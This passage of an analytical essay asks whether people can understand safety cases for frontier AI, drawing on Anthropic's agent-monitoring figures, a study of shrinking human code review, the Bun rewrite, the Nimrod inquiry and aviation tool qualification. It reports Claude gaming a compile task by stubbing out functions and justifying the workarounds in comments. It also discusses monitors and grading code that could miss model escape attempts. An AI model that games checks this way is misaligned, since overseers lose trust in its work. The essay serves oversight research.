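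In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* extended the figures from code to research. The company's R&D Automation Index uses the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude was working at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but none of the work had reached AL5.

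Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The index also doesn't measure how closely people supervised the work, since AL4 could include both someone who checks every result and someone who glances at a summary.

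The monitoring figures matter more for a safety case. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the billion or so decisions that Anthropic analysed that month. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes a second system that examines the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most urgent to people. Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people see about one transcript in every one to two million.

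At five minutes each, those 50 transcripts take about four hours to read. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 8,300 hours a week, or about 260 full-time readers, and reading everything would take at least 130,000 readers. Five minutes is probably too little time to read the transcript of an agent that has worked all afternoon. Even so, a company of Anthropic's size could afford a few hundred readers, so reading only 50 transcripts is partly a choice.

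All of these figures are Anthropic's own, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Anthropic was more cautious about their overall significance in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the company's merged code, but that the company did not believe AI had yet doubled the pace of its research.

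### Who reviewed the code at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence about human review, from an ordinary mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.

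The company gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, though the researchers credit AI with only part of it. Their main estimate of AI's effect is a 46% increase in output.

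Across the company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

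Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so the increase in comments came mostly from having more reviewers. Some of the pull requests approved without comment may have been read carefully, but it's impossible to tell from the records how many.

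The company's overall pull request times recovered because it let more changes bypass human reviewers, not because human review got faster. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the surge and 114 at its peak.

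The usual measures of quality changed little. Engineers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. An executive might conclude that much of the human review had been unnecessary.

I would be wary of that conclusion for a safety case, because engineers only revert a change after someone notices a problem.

He and his colleagues say that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that the merge rate means little once review becomes more lenient or automated. A software company can tolerate some of these gaps because its customers complain when something breaks. If the developer's grading code misses escape attempts, no customer will complain, and the recorded count will stay low.

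### A million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript. In May 2026 he had Claude translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He isn't a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used one of Anthropic's unreleased models.

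The translation added just over a million lines. At 150 lines an hour, one person would need about four years of working time to read them, and someone who read day and night for all 11 days would have covered 4%. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take one person more than a working day to read.

Sumner relied on tests and automated review instead of reading every line. Bun already had a large set of tests that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On one version of Linux, it included 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner waited until the tests passed on every platform and confirmed that they were actually running. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the change and assuming it was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the new code alongside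 the old.

Sumner's own attention mattered most when the process went wrong. When asked to make the code compile, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty ones and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. He had to read some of the code and recognise what was wrong, but he didn't have to read a million lines.

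Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke afterwards, and says his team has fixed them all. In one, a line of Zig checked a result and also carried out a necessary task. The matching line of Rust looked almost the same, but Rust drops such checks from the released version of a program, so the task no longer ran. The tests missed this, and a tired human reader could easily have missed it too.

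Bun suited this treatment unusually well because the old program defined what the new one should do. Anyone who doubted a line of the Rust code could compare it with the original Zig. The developer in the invented example has no comparable reference for how its model behaves when nobody is testing it.

### Volume, difficulty and pace

People may be unable to review something because there is too much of it, because it is too hard, or because it arrives too fast. The remedies are different:

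| Limit | Example from the developer's case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Volume: too much material for the hours available | The evidence takes 20,000 hours to read | More readers or less evidence |
| Difficulty: too hard for any available reader | Nobody on the staff can follow the proof about the network filter | A clearer proof, training or another expert |
| Pace: produced faster than the decision can wait | Engineers replace the grading code every day, and understanding one version takes a week | A later decision or slower production |

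When there is too much for the current reviewers to read, adding more solves the problem if they can divide the work. Adding reviewers helps much less when there is too little time, because if one person needs a week to understand the grading code, seven people still can't understand it in a day.

There is strong evidence that the volume of work limits how much of it people can review. This evidence includes the ninefold rise in pull requests that no person reviewed, the million lines of Rust and the flagged transcripts at Anthropic. The estimate of 260 readers suggests that hiring more people could relieve part of the problem, but no company could hire enough people to read everything.

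AI agents that make a billion small decisions in a month make more than 370 a second, which is clearly too fast for people to approve each one in advance. The evidence that pace prevents review is weaker for large decisions, which can usually wait. Sumner merged the translation after 11 days but held back its release, and the software company could have let its queue of pull requests grow. In both cases, AI systems produced code faster than people could review it, but neither case shows that anyone had to decide before reviewing the code.

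There is much less evidence that AI-written code is too difficult to understand. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their colleagues', including in how easily another engineer can understand and build on it. Sumner says anyone who understood Bun's old code can understand the new version. At the software company, reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-authored pull requests, which might mean the code was harder to understand, but they didn't ask for more rounds of revision. Mathematics and trained models provide better examples of difficulty. A specialist struggled to read one of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, and nobody could read the numerical settings of trained models even when people wrote all the code.

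People could probably understand most AI-written code and test records if they read them, so a developer can still choose which parts somebody must understand. This helps Bloomfield, because his demand that decision-makers understand the case would be impossible to meet if the material were beyond human understanding. More of it may become too hard for people to understand as AI systems take on harder research.

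### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to explain why their work is safe enough. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied to models the company had deployed externally and, in some cases, to models it used internally. The company's September proposal went further by asking for a safety case before frontier reinforcement learning begins. Training would have to wait for the safety case, which directly addresses the pace of development but doesn't reduce the volume of evidence to review.

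Under the proposal, the chief scientist could hold a veto over the run and decline to use it even if they did not understand the safety case. The manager in the invented example could likewise have a veto while knowing nothing about the grading code.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so a determined reader could finish it in a few days. It came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in safeguards in this edition and downgraded its own February safety verdict. The gap must have begun before the February report appeared. Readers of any such report depend on the developer to know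 about problems like this and disclose them.

Outsiders can criticise the argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that its conclusion lacked adequate support (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A reviewer could find that omission by understanding the argument, but not by reading more transcripts.

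Anthropic doesn't have to obtain such a review every time. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request an external review of a risk report but had not done so for the August edition, as Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Like OpenAI's veto, this power establishes who may intervene but not who has to understand the case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) comes closer to specifying this with its principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Somebody at the company must then understand the reasons, though it needn't be the person who approves the run.

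Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that frontier AI safety cases borrow the form of the method without its foundations. A developer can draw 400 claims in Goal Structuring Notation in an afternoon, especially with AI help, but it takes much longer to learn how frontier AI systems fail, which hazards to look for and what evidence would rule them out. The survey in Anthropic's February report is a good example, since it served as evidence but gave the argument little support. Kelly complained of unexplained evidence in older industries too, so weak foundations are not unique to AI.

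He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to track the code that people no longer examine. A modest improvement would be for the developer to track its unread evidence too, so that the manager could see which of the 400 claims depend on transcripts and code that nobody has opened.

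## Whether readable safety cases help people find errors

Supporters of comprehensible safety cases generally assume that readers find errors in them. If readers rarely do, a developer loses little by producing evidence that nobody reads. The best-known failure of a safety case, for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, seems at first to be evidence against the supporters' assumption.

### The Nimrod safety case

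On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. After the aircraft refuelled in mid-air, fuel leaked onto a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage, where the crew couldn't reach a fire and no automatic system could put one out. Poor design and later modifications had put fuel close to hot pipes decades earlier, and Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s.

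In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry he led, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems drew it up with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

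Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary of what was wrong. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and both included hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot pipes, which nobody had properly assessed. Many of the open hazards carried only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.

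In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the handover and approval of the safety case took place one warm afternoon, over PowerPoint slides. None of the operators or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. They would also have struggled to consult it, because the full case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, according to the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance *Safety cases*.

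So at least three groups of people might have caught the error:

| Possible readers | What they could have noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems' authors | Nobody had properly assessed hazard H73 | They left it open and implied that the work was complete |
| The project team and QinetiQ | Many hazards were still open | They accepted what they heard at the handover meetings |
| Operators and engineers at RAF Kinloss | Fuel could leak close to hot pipes | Nobody asked them, and few knew of the safety case |

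### Unreadable or unread

Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases, and three are clearly about comprehensibility. The cases were too long, used obscure language, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Most of the others concern who wrote the case, why they wrote it and what people did with it afterwards. Project teams hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, the consultants set out to show that it was safe, auditors checked the process rather than the substance, and the finished document went unused.

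Wider access to BAE Systems' safety case would probably have done more good than better prose. The document was kept on a terminal in Chadderton, so the engineers at Kinloss wouldn't have read it even if it had been ten pages of plain English. If every engineer at Kinloss had received the original, dull as it was, one of them might have searched it for fuel leaks and found that the entry for a fire beside the hot pipes was unfinished. But the document was long and obscure, and an engineer with a busy week might well have given up.

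The project team had less excuse for missing the error, because they didn't need to understand how fuel ignites to see that a hazard list with 40% of its entries open is incomplete. An official with the full list could presumably have counted the open entries in an afternoon. The Nimrod case is therefore poor evidence that readers can't find errors, because the people best placed to find this one either never saw the document or relied on a presentation about it.

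The inquiry is mild evidence that readers can find errors in a safety case, since its members examined this one after the crash and found it "riddled with errors". But they knew which aircraft had caught fire and roughly where, so they had a much easier job than a reviewer in 2004, who would have had to pick out H73 from the other hazards.

### Returning safety cases to the operators

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted the Ministry to rename them "Risk Cases", write them in-house with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers, and make them succinct and easy to understand. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints earlier, at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where an assistant chief inspector of railways called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective".

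Sixteen years after the Nimrod review, Fingleton (2025) reached a similar diagnosis for civil and military nuclear sites in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. The Prime Minister had asked him how to deliver nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without compromising safety. In his view, safety cases had become "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". He concluded that confusion about responsibilities, weak oversight and a limited understanding of daily operations had made them bigger, more complex and slower to approve. He recommended shortening them and returning them to their original purpose of helping the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for a site, to operate it.

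Fingleton drew on consultation responses, workshops and site visits, and he didn't cite individual responses because he wanted people to speak openly. These sources are reasonable evidence that people in the industry find their safety cases bloated, but complaints about length are little evidence of whether readers find more errors in short ones. He also says that the UK nuclear sector has an excellent safety record, but the record alone doesn't show whether the long safety cases contributed to it.

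One of Fingleton's proposals for defence is in tension with Haddon-Cave's findings on Nimrod. UK government guidance describes three lines of defence against risk: the people who manage it, the people who check how they manage it, and internal auditors. Fingleton found that the second and third lines were re-examining technical detail that the first had already covered. He wants the first line to do most of the technical review, the second to check the process and examine selected high-risk areas, and the third to check management and governance. But one of the twelve shortcomings Haddon-Cave listed was that auditors looked at process rather than substance. If the first line left a hazard like H73 open, the second would discover it only if it chose to examine that area.

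The value of a second technical reading depends on how many errors it finds that the first missed. If each reader finds half of the errors, and what one misses is independent of what the other misses, a second reading raises the share found from 50% to 75%. If the readers trained together and trust the same analysis, the second may find almost nothing new. An organisation would have to compare the two readers' findings to know whether the second reading was wasteful.

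The nuclear regulator, ONR, responded in June 2026 by replacing two guides for its inspectors, TAG-050 and TAG-051, with a single guide, TAG-001. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* describes the goal as practical documents that dutyholders use. Revised Safety Assessment Principles, the broader rules behind the guide, were due in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

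TAG-001 is more specific about readers than the defence standard, which uses only the word "comprehensible". ONR asks that a safety case be "accessible to and understandable by all of its users", including operators, maintenance staff, managers and the engineers who write it. These users should also help to prepare the case. The dutyholder must understand the case, its assumptions and the limits that follow from it. A nuclear company can therefore hire consultants to write its safety case, but it must be able to understand and act on their work.

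ONR applies the same principle to AI. A safety case should disclose where and how AI contributed to it, whether in drafting text, compiling arguments or analysing safety, and the dutyholder must make sure the material is fit for purpose. Under such a rule, the developer in the invented example would have to tell its assessor that an AI system wrote the grading code. The developer would also have to involve the engineers running the training, who might know, for instance, that agents can leave notes for one another in a shared folder.

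It is uncertain how much shorter the documents can become. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* argues that safety cases will inevitably have to stay detailed and technical enough to satisfy the regulator. A short report for operators, with the detail in supporting documents, would suit both operators and the regulator, but somebody would still have to read the detail.

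### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection, which would apply even to a short, well-written safety case that everyone had read. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her argument that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). The bias gets worse if they write the case after finishing the system, since by then they are under pressure to approve what they have built. Leveson also thinks many safety cases are mere paperwork.

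The Nimrod fits her description closely. The people involved widely assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and someone who believes that has little reason to spend much time on an open hazard.

If Leveson is right, making a case easier to read could do harm, because readers would follow a clear argument to the wrong conclusion. Haddon-Cave worries that because the top box of a Goal Structuring Notation diagram contains the claim that the system is safe, authors may fit their reasoning to that claim. He has seen diagrams that were yards long, and warns of "false comfort in complexity". Kelly, who did much to develop the notation, had also warned that colourful diagrams can dazzle people and make them overconfident.

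One reply is to change the claim from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled" and to say where more work is needed, as Kelly and his colleague John McDermid advised. An honest author of the Nimrod case would have found it hard to write that the risk from H73 was controlled, but a dishonest or hurried one could have written it as easily as the old claim.

Hawkins goes further and makes the search for problems part of writing the safety case. His example is an insulin pump. The safety case's writers begin with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, which they treat as a proposal. They divide it into three claims, one for each hazard in the hazard log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Before adding more detail, they must look for challenges to what they have written and address any they find. They repeat this at every level of the argument, and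 an independent reviewer examines the result later.

There are two kinds of challenge to a safety case, and finding them takes different kinds of reading. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, while an undercutting challenge shows that the argument doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. In the developer's case, a transcript of a real escape attempt would rebut the claim that the model doesn't try to escape. Evidence that none of the tests gave the model access to the shared folder would undercut the argument. An assessor could notice that gap by reading the claims and a description of the tests, which takes hours, but someone or something has to go through the evidence to find the transcript.

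In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that people only write safety cases at the end of development. They accept that the risk of confirmation bias should be taken seriously. They also distinguish trying a method in its natural industrial setting from illustrating it with an example, which they say has explanatory value but no external validity. By that standard, Hawkins's insulin pump example explains the method well but doesn't show whether people who use it to write safety cases find more errors.

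### How little anyone has measured

Researchers have spent decades studying how to write, draw, formalise and automate safety cases, but Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether safety cases make anything safer. They warn that safety cases risk a "crisis of legitimacy" without such evidence. The main study they found, which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill carried out for NASA in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, who were often positive. The study extracted seven claims about the benefits of safety cases and similar arguments, such as that they organise information more effectively than conventional methods. None of the seven claims is that they help readers find more errors.

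Practitioners' opinions deserve some weight because they have seen safety cases used on real projects. But an engineer who has spent two years writing a safety case has an incentive to believe the time was well spent. Engineers also may never hear about the errors that everyone missed, so the ones they remember are those that somebody caught.

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease published a taxonomy of fallacies in system safety arguments. Reviewers can use it to decide what to look for. But a catalogue of errors that people have found can't by itself show what share of errors they miss, which matters most to a developer who wants to know how useful human reading is.

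Comparing two independent reviews gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose two assessors separately read the 400 claims in a developer's safety case. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second assessor found half of the first assessor's 20 errors, so the second's 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 30. Together the assessors found 25, leaving about 5. The number remaining is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other too. Someone could reduce that problem by planting errors of varying difficulty beforehand and counting how many each assessor finds.

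Researchers could use the same technique to compare ways of presenting an argument. In 2020, M. S. Graydon proposed a template for hypotheses about safety cases, in which one form of argument gives a particular person more of a particular benefit than another form does. For example, assessors might find more errors in an argument when it is presented as a diagram than when it is written in prose. Habli and colleagues object that such a hypothesis leaves out the type of system and the setting. A diagram might help someone review a wheel brake but hinder someone reviewing an AI model with thousands of possible escape routes.

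Their second reason to doubt that simple experiments will be enough is that a safety case costs money a company could have spent on other safety work, so it should be compared with what that money would otherwise have bought. They sketch a study of aircraft software that compares three ways of justifying it: a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the records that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood and controlled the dangers better. They would then count the safety incidents that the software caused over five years of operation.

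Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make very little difference to familiar braking software but reduce incidents in software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. They also suggest that too much formality could backfire by hindering communication and hiding doubts that are difficult to formalise. If rigour does matter more for novel systems, a clear argument should help most with systems like frontier AI, but this is still a hypothesis. A five-year study would also be difficult for a developer whose models are obsolete within a year.

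They admit that the full study would be expensive. No senior manager is likely to pay for the same system to go through two complete safety processes just so researchers can compare them. They therefore recommend starting by observing real projects, guided by an explicit theory of how safety cases change what engineers do. They also want researchers to test rival theories, including unflattering ones. One might be that engineers learn a lot from writing the argument and that reviewers add little.

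### Writing and reviewing

This theory matters for AI development because a developer might keep human reviewers and let an AI system do the writing.

The limited evidence on whether writing a safety case helps people find errors is mostly testimony. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions to safety cases were. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work by stimulating engineers to understand their system better, which might not happen if the process were automatic. Haddon-Cave also blamed the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case. Hawkins quotes his conclusion that XV230 would not have been lost if they had prepared the case "with proper skill, care and attention". The RobotCorp team changed its design because of problems it found while writing its safety case, although it had no comparison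 group.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found a weak survey and a gap in the argument. Some of the RobotCorp team's defeaters came from an earlier review of Google DeepMind's safety case. These examples show that outside readers sometimes find real faults that authors have missed, but not how often this happens.

The following invented numbers illustrate why the split matters. In both columns, people start with 40 serious errors and end with 12:

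| | Authors find most errors | Reviewers find most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the start | 40 | 40 |
| Found while writing | 24 | 4 |
| Found while reviewing | 4 of the remaining 16 (25%) | 24 of the remaining 36 (67%) |
| Errors left | 12 | 12 |

Suppose an AI system now writes the case from the same starting point and doesn't notice any of the 40 errors. To leave only 12, reviewers have to find 28, or 70%. In the second column, they were already finding 67%, so they need to improve only slightly. In the first column, they were finding 25%, so they would have to find almost three times that share, probably with more to read.

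An AI author would notice some errors, and AI reviewers might find others, so the real change could be smaller. Nobody has published the figures a developer would need to fill in this table for its own safety case. Until someone does, a developer that automates all the writing but keeps every human reviewer may be giving up the more useful half of the human work.

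## Whether a qualified tool can replace reading its output

Programmers write in a language such as C, trust a compiler to translate it into machine code, and rarely read the result. Safety engineers also accept some unread output, but they first require tool qualification, which means showing that a software tool is dependable enough for people to use its output without the usual checks. If the developer in the invented example could qualify the AI system that wrote its 500,000 lines of code, nobody would have to spend two person-years reading them.

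### Aviation's rules for tools

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, covers tools in section 12.2, and its companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify them. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts both in its 2017 circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is the closely matching European version.

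A company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output. A tool whose output people verify needs no qualification, so an engineer could use a language model to write flight software today, provided the team checked its code as thoroughly as it would check a colleague's. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains that qualification aims to ensure a tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. The tool doesn't have to be perfect, because people doing the same work also make mistakes.

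The amount of evidence depends partly on what the company uses the tool for. DO-178C distinguishes three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check, so it could miss an error, and the company also cites its results as a reason to skip some other work.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the company claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

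The same program can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023) describes a program that checks code for faults such as numbers growing too large for their storage. If engineers use it only to automate part of a code review, criterion 3 applies. If they also leave out the safeguards that would catch such faults in flight because they trust the program, criterion 2 applies. Pothon compares the checks in DO-178C to a series of filters and says criterion 2 amounts to removing one, which is why it can require more evidence.

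The amount of evidence also depends on how dangerous the software is. A failure of level A software could be catastrophic, while a failure at level D would have minor effects. Together, the criterion and the software level determine the tool qualification level, or TQL:

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
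| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the strictest. (Ansys prints TQL-3 for criterion 1 at level D, but the FAA and the testing company Rapita Systems both give TQL-4.)

### The evidence at each level

At TQL-5, a tool's users write down what they need it to do, show that it does this in the environment where they will use it, and check whether its known bugs affect that use. They don't need to know how the tool works inside, so they can qualify a commercial product without the seller's help.

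At TQL-4, someone must describe all of the tool's functions, even those the user doesn't need, along with some detail of its architecture, and verify that the tool works as described. The requirements increase up to TQL-1, where qualifying the tool takes about as much effort as developing the aircraft software itself.

Qualification also applies to only one tool on one project. Another project can reuse it unchanged only if the tool's version, requirements and operating environment are the same and the required qualification level is no higher.

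A company can justify more trust in a tool gradually. Pothon describes a team that qualifies a tool at TQL-5, keeps doing its other checks, and records what they find. The team can then use that record to argue for TQL-4 and for dropping the checks that never find an error. The software company whose human reviews fell from 89% to 68% of pull requests could similarly have recorded for a year what the human reviewers caught that the AI reviewers missed.

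Tools that help to build other tools also need attention, such as the developer's grading code. This code is separate from the AI model under test, so a fault in it would hide an escape attempt rather than cause one. Under aviation's rules, criterion 3 and TQL-5 would apply if the developer used the code only to grade transcripts. If the developer also cited the low count as a reason to leave out a barrier, criterion 2 would apply, with TQL-4 for the most dangerous systems.

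The grading code's qualification level determines whether the language model that wrote it must also be qualified. At TQL-5 the model needs no qualification, because nobody has to show how the code was developed, although the code must still pass its tests. At TQL-4, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), the model must be qualified unless someone verifies what it wrote. Pothon adds that a tool which could insert an error into another tool has to meet the same level as the other tool. For grading code at TQL-4, the developer would then have to qualify its language model to TQL-4 or read the code.

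### Cars, factories and railways

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, gives more weight to whether someone would notice the tool's mistakes. Engineers first decide whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one (tool impact), and then how confident they are that something would prevent or catch the malfunction (tool error detection). The two answers give a tool confidence level, or TCL, which itemis, a company that sells engineering tools, sets out as follows:

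| Tool impact | Confidence of catching the malfunction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (TI1) | Doesn't matter | TCL1, no qualification |
| Possible (TI2) | High (TD1) | TCL1, no qualification |
| Possible (TI2) | Medium (TD2) | TCL2, qualification |
| Possible (TI2) | Low (TD3) | TCL3, the strictest qualification |

The tool confidence level depends on how a particular project uses the tool as well as on the tool itself, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out. A language model that writes code might need no qualification on a team with excellent tests but could be TCL3 on a team without them.

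ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool: a documented record of successful use, an evaluation of how its makers developed it, validation against its requirements, and development to a safety standard. In 2013 slides on TCL3 tools, the testing body TÜV SÜD listed the first two as highly recommended for the two lower levels of danger, and the last two for the two higher levels. A developer that relied mainly on its language model's good record would be using a method that the standard recommends more strongly for less dangerous functions.

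IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that ends up in the running program. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can miss an error in the software but can't introduce one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce one. Engineers have to justify their choice of tool in every class, and the 61508 Association (2024) says each T3 tool also needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. The software company AbsInt says that users must qualify each new version of a tool, and that the requirements in the railway standard EN 50128 are mostly identical. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in November 2023 (NEK, *Railway Applications*, 2023).

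### The reviews that a code generator removed

Ansys sells KCG, a code generator that turns engineers' diagrams of a control system into C or Ada code. The diagrams show how data flows through the system and how the system switches between modes such as taking off and landing. KCG is part of SCADE Suite, whose uses, according to Ansys, include Airbus flight controls, nuclear safety systems from Rolls-Royce and railway switching. KCG is qualified to TQL-1, and Ansys also provides evidence for using it as a T3 tool under IEC 61508 and EN 50716 and at TCL3 under ISO 26262.

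With an ordinary program, reviewers have to establish six things about the source code: that it meets the detailed requirements, fits the architecture, is verifiable, follows the coding standard, is traceable to the requirements, and is accurate and consistent. With KCG, the qualification evidence covers the first five and most of the sixth. Engineers still have plenty to do:

- They review the diagrams against the higher-level requirements, and simulate them.
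- They confirm that KCG's log contains no errors.
- They check that the program runs fast enough, fits in memory and doesn't produce numbers too large to store.
- They review the places where generated code meets handwritten code.
- They check the compiler that turns KCG's C into machine code. Ansys supplies sample code and tests for this, but engineers must confirm that their own code is no more complex than the sample.
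- They test the finished program on the aircraft's computer.

Users may skip verifying the generated code only if nobody has modified it, according to Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C*.

This account comes from a seller, who has an obvious interest in advertising the savings. AdaCore's *TQL 1 Qualification of a Model Based Code Generator* (2016), a set of slides about the same kind of tool, lists similar reductions in review and testing under a heading that includes "SAVE MONEY". But Pothon, writing for tool users generally, describes much the same division of labour. In his words, qualification gives confidence that "What is in the model is in the code", where "model" means the diagram, but it gives no confidence that the diagram is right.

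That limit matters because many serious mistakes arise before anyone writes code. MathWorks' *Airbus Helicopters Accelerates Development of DO-178B Certified Software with Model-Based Design* reports Airbus Helicopters' estimate that up to 90% of the problems it discovered late came from the specification and design. The figure comes from a customer story, and the company rarely had trouble with coding, so other companies' figures could be much lower. Still, it suggests that reviewers who stop reading generated code can make better use of the time by checking the specification and design.

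Engineers using KCG therefore still had to read, but they read the diagrams instead of the code, and the diagrams are easier to follow for the people who understand the aircraft. A developer that asks a language model for grading code has only a prompt in place of the diagrams, and no manual defines exactly which program a prompt describes.

### Checking each translation

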